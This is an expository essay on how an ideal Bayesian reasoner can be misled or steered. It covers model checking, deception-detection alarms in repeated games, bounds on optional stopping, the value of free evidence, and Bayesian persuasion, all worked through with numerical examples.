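Surprise may still be a useful warning that the reasoner has overlooked something. In one anecdote, somebody in an internet chat room said that a friend with sudden chest pains had called an ambulance, that the crew had told him it was nothing and left, and that the pains were getting worse. One listener was puzzled, because he understood that ambulance crews took nearly everyone to hospital for fear of being sued. But he also remembered doctors staying calm about symptoms that had alarmed him, so he replied that the crew must have been right. In fact, the friend had made the story up.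 The listener concluded that he should have taken his puzzlement more seriously, since either the story or his understanding of how ambulance crews behave had to be wrong.

Crews do make mistakes, so the puzzlement alone did not prove that the story was invented. Suppose that 2% of such stories are invented, that half of the invented ones include a crew that leaves, and that real crews leave such a patient 1% of the time. The odds that this story is invented are then 0.02 × 0.5 to 0.98 × 0.01, or about even. An ideal reasoner with these credences would go from 2% to about 50% by conditionalization alone, without needing a feeling of puzzlement to remind it that the story might be invented.

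An alarm could help the ideal reasoner only if none of its hypotheses is true. In that case, conditionalization moves credence towards the hypotheses that fit the data least badly, but the credences still sum to 1, so they don't show that every hypothesis fits badly. Statisticians have the same problem with their models. George Box argued in 1980 that a Bayesian should therefore estimate the unknowns assuming the model is right, and separately criticize the model by checking how probable it made the observed data.

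In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that this second job, which they call model checking, lies outside the Bayesian theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses. They think good Bayesian statisticians work more like scientists who propose a hypothesis and then try to refute it. Gelman (2008) writes in *Comment* that he assumes from the start that the model is wrong and uses checks to explore how it differs from the data. One common check is to simulate many datasets from the fitted model and see whether the real data look like them.

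A check of this kind would work against a careless enemy. Suppose the reasoner is certain that one messenger in five is an agent, but the enemy has doubled the proportion to two in five. Out of a thousand messengers, each reporting on a different bridge, the reasoner expects about 600 to say "open", with a standard deviation of about 15. Instead, about 700 do. No single report is remarkable, but the total is more than six standard deviations too high, so something must be wrong with the reasoner's assumptions.

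Looking at many reports together also avoids two weaknesses of the simple measures. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) argues that both surprisal and Bayesian surprise score one observation at a time, and that Bayesian surprise suffers from increasing "posterior stubbornness". Once a reasoner has seen a lot of evidence, one more observation hardly changes its beliefs, so its Bayesian surprise is small even if that observation is a sign of trouble. This helps a swindler who has spent years earning someone's trust.

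However, somebody has to decide what to check. If the only hypothesis is that a coin is fair, twenty heads in a row are exactly as probable as any other sequence of twenty tosses, so the sequence's surprisal doesn't indicate that anything is wrong. The number of heads would, but we look at that number because we already suspect that coins may be biased.

### An alarm for outmatched agents

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for agents that face a deceiver they cannot model. Their agents reason about each other to a limited depth. A depth-0 agent treats its opponent as following simple rules. A depth-1 agent models a depth-0 opponent, including that opponent's beliefs, and so on. Each agent updates its credences by Bayes's rule, but has no hypothesis for an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does.

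Their main test is a twelve-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The depth-0 receiver believes the sender is one of three types. Two are self-interested, one insisting on keeping at least a tenth of the money and the other at least half. Both start with offers close to zero and raise them when the receiver refuses, so refusing can be worthwhile. The third type makes offers at random, so refusing has no effect on later offers and the best response is to accept everything.

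The real sender is self-interested, reasons at depth 1 and pretends to be random. It begins with a fairly generous offer, which a simple self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver is confident that the sender is random, the sender cuts its offers sharply. This works because a random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with equal probability, so every offer has a surprisal of about 3.5 bits, whether it is generous or low. In the same way, twenty heads are as probable as any other sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin. The receiver therefore still believes that the sender is random, attributes the low offers to bad luck, and accepts them. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

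Alon and colleagues give the receiver two checks besides Bayesian updating. The first tests whether the sequence of offers is typical of any type of sender the receiver knows about. The receiver simulates 200 sequences for each type, compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares their sizes with the compressed size of the real sequence. A monotonous run of low offers compresses much better than a random sequence. The second check compares the receiver's total winnings with what it should have won against each type. If no type passes both checks, the receiver concludes that the sender is outside its model and refuses all further offers. This reduces both players' winnings, but the sender knows the rule in advance and so has a reason to behave better.

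With the alarm on, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40% at the settings shown. The check on winnings usually went off before the check on typicality. The sender still pretended to be random, but it now varied its offers and made enough generous ones to stay within the limits for as long as that was profitable. Alon and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. But the imitation cost the sender money, some of which went to the receiver.

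The alarm also went off against senders that really were random. In simulations, the probability of a false alarm by the end of the game was close to 1 with strict settings and below one half only with the loosest. Even a loose alarm reduced the receiver's average winnings against a random sender from the expected 0.5 a round to about 0.4. No setting was best against every kind of sender. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar oversensitivity might contribute to paranoia in people.

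They also tested the alarm in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the other has to guess from the first player's moves. An informed player at depth 1 misleads an opponent at depth 0 by opening with a move that suggests the wrong table. An opponent at depth 2 recognizes the trick and profits from it, but the informed player can't imagine such an opponent and attributes the losses to chance. The players don't see their winnings until the end, so only the typicality check can help. When it goes off, the informed player switches to the move with the best worst case, and both players end up with nothing.

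Alon and colleagues give a good argument for why such alarms should work. A deceiver that behaved exactly like an honest agent would gain nothing, because the victim has already chosen its best response to that behavior. To benefit, the deceiver must at some point act differently, and the victim may then notice. They concede, however, that a good enough imitation would escape their checks.

### Hiding in ordinary evidence

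The argument assumes that the victim can observe whatever the deceiver does differently. In the bargaining game it can, because it sees its own winnings, but at the bridge it may see only the reports. Suppose again that the enemy has secretly doubled its agents to two messengers in five, but this time tells them to be more careful. When the bridge is closed, they always say "open". When it is open, they toss a coin to decide what to say. The first column below shows what the reasoner expects for a thousand messengers and bridges, and the second shows the true averages.

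| | Expected | True |
|---|---|---|
| Says "open", bridge open | 460 | 370 |
| Says "open", bridge closed | 140 | 230 |
| Says "closed", bridge open | 40 | 130 |
| Says "closed", bridge closed | 360 | 270 |

The reasoner hears "open" 600 times and "closed" 400 times, exactly as it expected. No check on the reports alone can find anything wrong, because the enemy has matched the frequencies the reasoner expected. But the bridge is now open in only 62% of the cases where the reasoner is 77% confident that it's open, and closed in only 68% of the cases where the reasoner is 90% confident that it's closed. To discover this, the reasoner needs a source of evidence that the enemy doesn't control. It could visit some of the bridges, for example, and the table would then differ from its expectations in every row.

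A deceiver can sometimes benefit without changing even the hidden pattern of events. *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) analyzes a game between a predator and its prey in a forest. In each period, the forest makes a sound with a fixed probability, independently of other periods. If there is a predator, each of its steps also makes a sound, which the prey can't tell from a natural one. The predator hears the natural sounds before deciding whether to move, so it can step when the forest is noisy without the prey hearing an extra sound. The more steps it takes, the more likely its attack is to succeed. The prey can stay vigilant, which is tiresome but safe, or relax.

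A perfectly patient predator can wait and move only when natural sounds cover its own. The prey is then equally likely to hear the same sounds whether or not a predator is there, so every likelihood ratio is 1, the prey's credence in danger never changes, and the Bayesian surprise is zero in every period. Noor and Payró call this a Moriarty strategy, after Sherlock Holmes's enemy. Strictly speaking, the predator has hidden from the prey rather than misled it, since the prey's credences have not moved. Suppose the prey gets a payoff of 1 for relaxing and surviving, 0 for being caught, and 0.8 for staying vigilant. It will relax as long as its credence in danger is at most 0.2, and the Moriarty strategy is an equilibrium if the prey's prior is that low.

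If the prey is more suspicious, the predator may also step during natural silences, and this can leave a trace. Noor and Payró consider prey that relaxes completely until it has heard a certain number of sounds and is partly alert from then on. Before that point, the predator can't keep stepping in silence with the same positive probability. If it did, a long enough silence would convince the prey that the forest was safe, and the prey would no longer become alert as the equilibrium requires. The predator must step less and less often as a silence continues, so each further period of silence tends to become more likely, whereas in a safe forest its probability would stay the same. This is called a hot-hand effect, where a streak becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts.

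Noor and Payró find a more striking version in a strategy meant to calm a very suspicious prey. The predator steps during silences so often that hearing nothing becomes strong evidence of safety. With a prior of 0.5 for danger, the payoffs above, and a forest that is naturally noisy half the time, the predator steps in three quarters of the natural silences, which makes a sound in the first period 87.5% likely. If the prey hears nothing, its credence in danger drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and it relaxes. If it hears a sound, it becomes more suspicious, so a later silence must be even stronger evidence to reassure it, and the predator must step during silences more often. After one sound, the probability of another is about 93%, and it rises to 96% and then 98% with each further sound.

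This last result is doubtful. With these figures, the chance that a silence ever comes in a dangerous forest is only one in four, although Noor and Payró hold that one will almost surely come eventually and calm the prey. If none comes, the sounds go on forever and the prey becomes practically certain that there is a predator. A strategy that usually exposes the predator can hardly be its best choice, so this is probably not an equilibrium. The results about the Moriarty strategy and the alert prey do not depend on this one.

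Noor and Payró suggest that streaks of this kind might explain why people tend to believe that a run of luck is due to end (the gambler's fallacy). Prey with this belief would find long streaks more suspicious than a correct reasoner would, and might escape sooner. But it would also be frightened by many harmless streaks, like the receiver whose alarm is too strict.

Noor and Payró's real-life example is the luxury group LVMH's attempt to take over its rival Hermès. French law required buyers to disclose holdings above 5%, so LVMH bought 4.9% at a time, partly through financial firms, and its purchases looked like ordinary trading. According to Noor and Payró, the plan failed because Hermès noticed that very little of its stock was being traded on the market.

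## What an ideal reasoner can rule out before the evidence arrives

An ideal reasoner can't prevent a message from misleading it, but it can work out in advance how often this is likely to happen. If its probabilities are right, nobody can design an experiment that is sure to raise its credence in a claim of their choice, and a false claim has only a small chance of ever looking nearly certain to it, however long someone keeps collecting evidence.

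### The expected posterior

Suppose the reasoner is about to learn whether E is true. Its credence in H will become either P(H | E) or P(H | not E). The average of these two, weighted by how probable each is, equals the prior:

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

In the bridge example, the reasoner assigns probability 0.6 to hearing "open", which would raise its credence that the bridge is open to 0.767, and probability 0.4 to hearing "closed", which would lower it to 0.1. The probability-weighted average is 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.5, the same as its initial credence.

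Any observation that might raise an ideal reasoner's credence in a claim must also have some chance of lowering it. A reasoner that knew tomorrow's evidence would make it more confident should already be more confident. If its credence is 0.9 and it is 99% sure that the next report will support the claim, a supporting report can raise the credence to at most 0.909, and only if an unsupportive report would refute the claim completely. The same limit applies to a sender who chooses what the reasoner will learn, although the theory of Bayesian persuasion shows that such a sender can still have considerable influence.

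The rule describes what the reasoner expects while it doesn't know the truth. Someone who knows the bridge is closed, and agrees with the reasoner about the messengers, expects the reasoner's credence in "open" to drop from 0.5 to 0.28 × 0.767 + 0.72 × 0.1, or about 0.29. More generally, evidence tends to move credences towards the truth. If p is the prior credence in H and c the posterior, the average of c in the cases where H is true equals the average of c² over all cases, divided by p. The average of c² is never less than the square of the average of c, which is p², so the average credence in a true claim is never less than p.

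### A limit on persistence

An experimenter who can't rely on one observation may collect many. *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) sets limits on what this can achieve, building on results from Savage and the statistician D. Kerridge.

Suppose the reasoner's prior for H is p, and an experimenter shows it one piece of evidence after another, intending to stop as soon as its credence reaches q. Let R be the event that this ever happens. When it does, the reasoner gives H a probability of at least q, so P(H and R) is at least q × P(R). But P(H and R) cannot be greater than P(H), which is p. Therefore

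P(R) ≤ p / q

A reasoner that starts at 0.5 has at most a 53% chance of ever becoming 95% confident in H. Nearly all of this comes from the cases where H is true, so the limit for a false hypothesis is much lower. When the credence reaches q, the odds on H are at least q to 1 − q. The probability of "not H and R" is therefore at most (1 − q)/q times that of "H and R", which makes it at most p(1 − q)/q. Dividing by the probability that H is false gives

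P(R | not H) ≤ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

The bound on this chance is one divided by the likelihood ratio that would take the reasoner from p to q. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.95, that ratio is 19, so the bound is about 5.3%, however many observations the experimenter is prepared to make. For p = 0.01 and the same q, the bound is about 1 in 1,900.

In *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, Fowlie (2021) gives the argument for any prior odds and remarks that an experimenter who waits for a false hypothesis to win could well be sampling forever. The limit is weaker when there are many rival hypotheses. With ten equally probable hypotheses, the credence in the true one has up to a 47% chance of falling to 0.05 at some point, since it starts at 0.1 and only has to halve.

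### Savage, Armitage and the experimenter who stops when it suits him

Statisticians were arguing about such experimenters long before 1996. Many statisticians test a hypothesis by calculating a p-value, which is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as those observed. They usually reject the hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. But the p-value depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. In an example from Fletcher's *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (2023), someone catches fruit flies to test whether half of them have white eyes, and finds nine with white eyes and three with red. If the plan was to catch twelve flies, the p-value is 0.07. If the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly, it is 0.03, so the same data lead to rejection only under the second plan. The plan makes no difference to a Bayesian, because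 it changes the probability of the data by the same factor under every hypothesis, and this factor cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

An experimenter can exploit the p-value by taking measurements until their mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and then stopping. He is certain to succeed eventually, even if the true mean is zero. The statistician I. J. Good liked to say that a follower of R. A. Fisher, unlike a Bayesian, could cheat in this way "by pretending he has a plane to catch". Mayo (2013), in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, recalls hearing this many times before she objected. Her approach requires the experimenter to report an error rate that accounts for all those attempts, while the Bayesian can ignore them. She suggested to Good that the real lesson was that the Bayesian is allowed to cheat, and he replied that he had never thought of it that way.

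The two sides had already met in London in July 1959, at a discussion published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). Savage said that data meant the same thing even if the experimenter had stopped because he thought he had enough to overthrow a theory. The statistician Peter Armitage agreed that this followed from Bayes's rule, but thought it counted against the Bayesians. He warned of an experimenter who stopped once his data were far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He also asked whether such an experimenter could be sure of pushing the true value as far as he liked into the tail of a Bayesian's posterior.

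Savage answered that this was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine. He imagined an urn holding either three red balls and one black or three black and one red, and nobody knows which. An experimenter who wants people to believe the urn is mostly red draws a ball, puts it back, and repeats this until the likelihood ratio in favor of mostly red exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black one divides it by 3, so he needs to draw three more reds than blacks. Suppose the urn is really mostly black, and let x be his chance of ever getting one red ahead. He does so on the first draw with probability 1/4. Otherwise he is one behind and must gain two, so x = 1/4 + (3/4)x², which gives x = 1/3. His chance of ever getting three ahead is therefore (1/3)³, or 1/27, and if he never does, he goes on drawing forever.

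Armitage had in mind a different kind of case, in which the experimenter measures an unknown quantity μ that the reasoner thinks could be anywhere in a broad range around zero. Savage said that if μ is negative, the experimenter has at most a one in ten chance of ever multiplying the reasoner's odds that μ is positive by ten. But he admitted that if μ is only very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed. He did not think this mattered, because the reasoner had been very sure from the start that μ was not so close to zero.

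The limit of one tenth is therefore an average over all the ways the hypothesis could be false, weighted by the reasoner's own credences. If the average chance of being misled is at most 5.3%, the chance in a situation with half the weight is at most 10.5%. For a situation with only 1% of the weight, the limit is above 100%, so it provides no protection. A smooth prior gives zero probability to μ being exactly zero. If μ is zero, the experimenter can push zero as far into the tail of the posterior as he likes, so the answer to Armitage's question was really yes. Mayo reports that Berger and Wolpert, who defended Savage's view of stopping, conceded that an experimenter can honestly lead a Bayesian with a flat prior to conclude that μ is not zero. They held that this would look misleading only to a non-Bayesian.

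A reasoner that thinks μ may be exactly zero can protect itself by giving that value a credence of, say, 0.5. If μ is zero, that credence has at most a 5.3% chance of ever falling to 0.05. The statistician D. R. Cox complained at the meeting that using such a prior prejudges the issue, because it gives hardly any credence to values that are tiny but not zero. Savage accepted that such priors often don't reflect what someone really thinks.

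People still have much the same argument. In the comments on Gelman's blog post *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, a reader said that in his simulations, where he had set the true effect to zero, optional stopping could make wrong conclusions more than 15 times as likely. Another reader replied that he should have drawn the true effects from the prior, in which case he might have found no bias. The first reader was asking what happens when the effect has one particular value, and the second was asking what happens on average over the prior.

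Fletcher argues that an experiment should not count as strong evidence for a hypothesis if it is very likely to support that hypothesis even when the hypothesis is false. The bounds only partly address this objection. They limit how often a reasoner can expect to be misled, given its own prior probabilities, but it may still be likely to be misled if certain hypotheses are true.

The bounds also assume that the reasoner sees all the data. The man with the urn could cheat by restarting after every unsuccessful run of draws and reporting only the run in which he got three reds ahead. He would eventually succeed with either urn, so the likelihood ratio for his report would be close to 1. An ideal reasoner that knew what he was doing would learn almost nothing from it.

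### Infinitely many possibilities

All these results need credences that add up properly, which can fail when there are infinitely many possibilities. Statisticians sometimes use an *improper prior*, which spreads credence evenly over an unlimited range, so that the total is infinite instead of 1. We can see what goes wrong by spreading a proper prior ever more widely. Suppose the reasoner gives a credence of 0.5 to μ being exactly zero, and spreads the rest over a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation s. It then measures μ once, with a standard error of 1, and the result is 2. The likelihood ratio in favor of zero is

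√(1 + s²) × exp(−2s² / (1 + s²))

This is about 0.5 when s is 1, 1.4 when s is 10, and 135 when s is 1,000. For any finite s, the expected posterior still equals the prior, because a reasoner with s = 1,000 expects a nonzero μ to produce a reading in the hundreds, which would reduce its credence in zero to almost nothing. But as s grows without limit, the credence in zero approaches 1 whatever the reading. A reasoner with the limiting prior would know before measuring that it was about to become certain of a claim it now thinks only 50% likely.

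The mathematician Lester Dubins gave a simpler example. The reasoner's credence in H is 1/2, and it is about to see a positive whole number, n. If H is true, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If H is false, every positive whole number is equally likely, so each has probability zero. By Bayes's rule,

P(H | n) = (1/2 × 1/2ⁿ) / (1/2 × 1/2ⁿ + 1/2 × 0) = 1

Whatever number it sees, the reasoner becomes certain of H, and by its own prior it will be wrong half the time.

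These credences violate countable additivity, one of the usual axioms of probability. It requires the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them is true. A list of zeros adds up to 0, and here it would have to add up to 1. But Dubins's credences are allowed if we require only *finite additivity*, which applies the same rule just to finite lists. In the discussion he published with colleagues, Savage reported that Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability, had always denied that countable additivity was essential to probability. If de Finetti was right, a coherent reasoner can be led to a foregone conclusion.

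This matters little in practice, because a real instrument has a limited number of possible readings. Suppose a six-digit display shows the number, or "overflow" if the number is too long. "Overflow" would then be practically certain if H were false and almost impossible if H were true, and the expected posterior would equal the prior again.

### The value of free evidence

In Dubins's example, the reasoner would pay not to look at the number. If it has a ticket that pays $100 when H is false, it values the ticket at $50 now. But it knows that it would give the ticket away after seeing the number. An ordinary reasoner would never pay to avoid free evidence, because looking at it before making a decision never lowers the expected utility of the decision.

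Frank Ramsey proved this in a note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, which was still unpublished when he died in 1930 and later appeared as Ramsey (1990). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes a related argument that the Polish logician Hosiasson published in 1931. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954, and Raiffa and Schlaifer treated the subject in 1961. The theorem is best known from a short paper that Good wrote in 1967 in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence.

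Suppose the reasoner must choose between the road over the bridge and a ford. The ford is worth 20 to it for certain. The bridge road is worth 100 if the bridge is open and −100 if it is closed. At a credence of 0.5 that the bridge is open, the bridge road has an expected value of 0, so the reasoner would take the ford. If it listens to the messenger first, it will take the bridge road when it hears "open", with an expected value of 53.3, and the ford when it hears "closed". Its expected value before listening is therefore 0.6 × 53.3 + 0.4 × 20, or about 40, twice the 20 it would get without the messenger.

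The general proof is almost as short. Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a after evidence e. Then

sum over e of P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e) ≥ max over a of [sum over e of P(e) × EU(a | e)]

The left side is the expected benefit when the reasoner sees the evidence before choosing the best act, and the right side is the expected benefit when it must choose one act for all the evidence it might see. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the evidence shows. Ramsey reached the same result by showing that a graph of the reasoner's expected benefit against its credence curves upward. By the expected-posterior rule, the possible new credences average out to the old one, and on such a curve the average benefit across the new credences is at least as high as the benefit at the old credence.

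Ahmed and Salow warn in *Don't Look Now* that the gain is only in expectation. In 14% of cases the reasoner will hear "open" when the bridge is closed, and will lose 100 when it could have had 20 from the ford. They also set out the theorem's conditions. Getting the evidence must not use up money, time or opportunities. It also must not change the facts that determine how well each act turns out, as it would if the enemy saw the reasoner listening and closed the bridge. The reasoner must maximize expected utility, update by conditionalization, and know that it will do both. Finally, the possible pieces of evidence must not overlap. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extended the theorem to evidence that the reasoner isn't certain of, using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for such evidence.

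Ahmed and Salow illustrate the effect of overlapping evidence with a clock that has a single hand and 60 unmarked positions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. If the hand points to 53, the person learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so their credence that the position is even becomes 2/3. If the hand points to an even position, their credence that it is odd becomes 2/3. Suppose that a bet on "odd" and a bet on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay $1. The person would buy neither bet before looking, but after looking they will always buy the losing one.

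In another version, they see the hand for slightly longer when it is at an odd position. They don't notice the extra time, but it lets them read the position exactly. Their credence in "odd" then rises to 1 if the position is odd and to 2/3 if it is even, so looking is certain to make them more confident that the position is odd.

These failures depend on the person not knowing what their own evidence is. If they knew that the glance had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 open, they could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that one could dispute whether we can lack this knowledge. An ideal reasoner of the kind described here conditions on exactly what it has observed and how, so it would not make these losing bets.

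### Processes the reasoner never considered

The most serious weakness of all these guarantees is that the reasoner calculates them with its own probabilities. George Barnard, another statistician at the 1959 meeting, raised this problem when he said that probabilities add up to 1 only if we have listed every possible hypothesis. He said we never can, because someone with more imagination may always think of an explanation we missed. Savage suggested adding "something else" to the list with a small probability. Barnard asked how probable it was that a penny would land heads given "something else". Nobody could say, and without that figure the reasoner can't apply Bayes's rule to that hypothesis. Dennis Lindley, who took Savage's side, answered that the other probabilities were conditional on nothing new turning up. The statistician E. S. Pearson replied that people know this at the start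 but forget it by the time they reach the answer.

The possibility a reasoner leaves out can be an ordinary one. In *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, Gelman notes that a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule only if the model allows for changes over time. If a treatment works better in some months than in others and the model omits this, an experimenter can mislead the Bayesian by stopping at a favorable moment.

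An enemy can do more damage. Suppose several messengers report on the same bridge, and the reasoner is certain that each independently has a one in five chance of being an enemy agent. In fact, the bridge is closed and the enemy has replaced every messenger with an agent, so they all say "open". Each report multiplies the reasoner's odds that the bridge is open by 3.3, and after three reports it is 97% confident. It had calculated that, if the bridge were closed, its credence in "open" would have at most a one in nineteen chance of ever reaching 95%. Against this enemy, its credence reaches 95% every time and keeps rising with further reports.

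If the reasoner had instead given 1% credence to all the messengers being agents, three reports would still have raised its credence that the bridge was open to 96%. But honest messengers would sometimes say "closed", so a long run of only "open" reports would gradually make the reasoner suspicious. After fifty such reports, its credence that the bridge was open would be down to 72%, and after a hundred it would be back to about 51%.

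## How an informed party can steer a reasoner who makes no mistakes

The enemy who replaced every messenger succeeded because the reasoner was wrong about the messengers. But a sender can often influence a receiver to his own advantage even when the receiver knows exactly what he wants and how he decides what to say. He can choose which tests to run, withhold unfavorable facts, or behave honestly until he has more to gain from a betrayal. Economists have worked out how much a sender can achieve with each method.

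### Choosing the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. By law, the prosecutor must report the full results of his investigation, but he decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

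If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he finds out the truth every time, she convicts 30%. His best choice is a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also does so for three innocent defendants in seven. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Result points to guilt | 30 | 30 |
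| Result points to innocence | 0 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge's credence in guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers when she is indifferent, but a slightly more accurate test would persuade her without this assumption.) She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to maximize convictions.

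Half of the people she convicts are innocent. Her verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. Her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones. By her own standards she is no worse off, but only the prosecutor has benefited from the investigation.

The judge is still unfoolable in most of the four senses. She is never certain of anything false. Averaged over all defendants, her credence in the truth rises from 0.58 to 0.70, so she is right to expect the test to improve her credences, and she is no worse off for listening. But for the 30 innocent people she convicts, the result misleads her by raising her credence in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5. It is debatable whether the prosecutor deceives her in these cases, since he reports honestly and doesn't know which defendants are innocent.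 He clearly steers her, though, because he gets the verdict he wants 60 times by deciding what she will learn. In half of those cases, the evidence moves her closer to the truth.

Kamenica and Gentzkow use a graph to find the best test in general. The horizontal axis is the judge's credence in guilt, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's expected payoff at that credence, which is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. A test splits the judge's prior into several possible posteriors, and by the expected-posterior rule their weighted average must equal the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so any split that obeys the rule can be produced by some test. If a test splits the prior between two posteriors, a straight line between the corresponding points on the graph gives the prosecutor's average payoff, which is the line's height directly above the prior.

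He therefore wants the highest such line. The best he can do at each prior is given by the *concave closure* of the graph, the lowest curve that never bends upward and never falls below the graph, like a string stretched tight over it. Here the string rises straight from 0 at a credence of 0 to 1 at a credence of 0.5, and is flat after that. Above the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the conviction rate. The two ends of the sloping part are the posteriors that the best test produces, 0 and 0.5, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. By Bayes's rule, the test must then point to guilt for an innocent defendant with probability

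0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7

The sender's gain from persuasion is the gap, at the receiver's prior credence, between the graph of his expected payoff against her credence and a string stretched tightly over that graph. If her response rises in proportion to her credence, and his payoff rises in proportion to her response, the graph is a straight line and he gains nothing from any test. If she can choose between only a few actions, the graph has steps, which create gaps. A sender with any information he would want to share can then almost always profit.

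With the best tests for the sender, as with the prosecutor's, the receiver does what the sender likes least only when she is certain that it is right. Otherwise, apart from some special cases, she is on the verge of choosing differently. The prosecutor makes the judge only as sure of guilt as she must be to convict. The chance of ever raising her credence from 0.3 to 0.5 is at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and his test reaches this limit.

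A judge who required a credence of 0.95 would convict at most 32% of defendants, and the prosecutor's best test would make her right in 98% of cases. But she would have to keep to this rule even when a result raised her credence in guilt to 0.6, although she would then expect to make fewer mistakes by convicting. A prosecutor who knew that she would give in would not use the better test. In this game, a judge who always makes the best decision on the evidence she has therefore gets worse evidence than one who keeps to the stricter rule.

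The judge would also do better with some evidence that the prosecutor did not control. Suppose that she will see a weak clue, which points to guilt 60% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 40% of the time if not. The clue alone could not lead her to convict, because it can raise her credence in guilt only from 0.3 to 0.39. But if the prosecutor's test left her credence at 0.5, a clue pointing to innocence would make her acquit. His best response is a more accurate test that leaves her at 0.6, so that she convicts whatever the clue shows. This test points to guilt for 50 defendants out of 100, of whom 30 are guilty. The judge is now right in 80 cases, even though the clue never changes a verdict.

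The prosecutor also needs to know what the judge believes before she sees the test. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors were all as zealous as possible, half of the people convicted were guilty, so the guilt rate is 20%. If they were all trying to get people acquitted, everyone convicted and half of those acquitted were guilty, so the guilt rate is 70%. To be sure of convicting at least 40%, the new prosecutor should assume the lowest rate and use a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. If 30% are actually guilty, the judge will then be right in 82.5% of cases, so she benefits from his ignorance.

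### Making the report believable

The prosecutor's method works only because the judge can rely on his reports. If the prosecutor could make up results, he would report guilt every time. The judge would know this, ignore the reports and acquit everyone. The prosecutor therefore needs *commitment*, meaning that he must be unable to change or hide a result once he has it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that such commitment is realistic in some settings. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enroll any patients. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, agrees that such cases exist but thinks full commitment is not very realistic for most conversations between people. However, Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove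 that no other form of communication can benefit a sender more than this one. The 60% conviction rate is therefore the most any prosecutor could get from this judge just by controlling what she hears.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study what happens when the sender's commitment to a procedure is unreliable. In their model, an institution follows the procedure it announced with some probability, and otherwise the sender secretly dictates the report. Suppose a forensic laboratory works this way, and the prosecutor always dictates a report of guilt. If 70 of 100 defendants are innocent and the laboratory's own test is perfect, innocent defendants are reported guilty only when the prosecutor dictates the report. The judge will convict on these reports only if no more than 30 innocent defendants receive one. So even with a perfect test, the laboratory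 must be independent at least 4/7 of the time, or about 57%, for the judge to convict on its reports.

Above that level of credibility, the prosecutor still gets his 60 convictions by asking the laboratory for a more accurate test, which makes up for the reports he falsifies. Below it, the judge ignores every report and the prosecutor gets no convictions. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They prove that whenever commitment benefits the sender, a collapse happens for some prior and some level of credibility.

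A receiver can sometimes gain from her own distrust. In one example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can make a large investment (counted as 2), a small one (counted as 1), or none. A large investment earns 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. If the central bank is fully independent, the leader orders a vague report from it, which leaves the firm's credence in a good economy at either 3/4 or 1/4. The firm then invests 1.5 on average and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report.

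If the bank is independent only two thirds of the time, a vague report will no longer persuade the firm to make a large investment, so the leader's best choice is to order a fully accurate one. The firm then invests 4/3 on average, and its expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank is any less independent than this, the firm ignores the report and makes a small investment. The judge does not benefit from lower credibility, because a test pointing to innocence was already conclusive and the prosecutor could not regain her trust by disclosing more evidence of innocence. She is right 70% of the time at every level of credibility.

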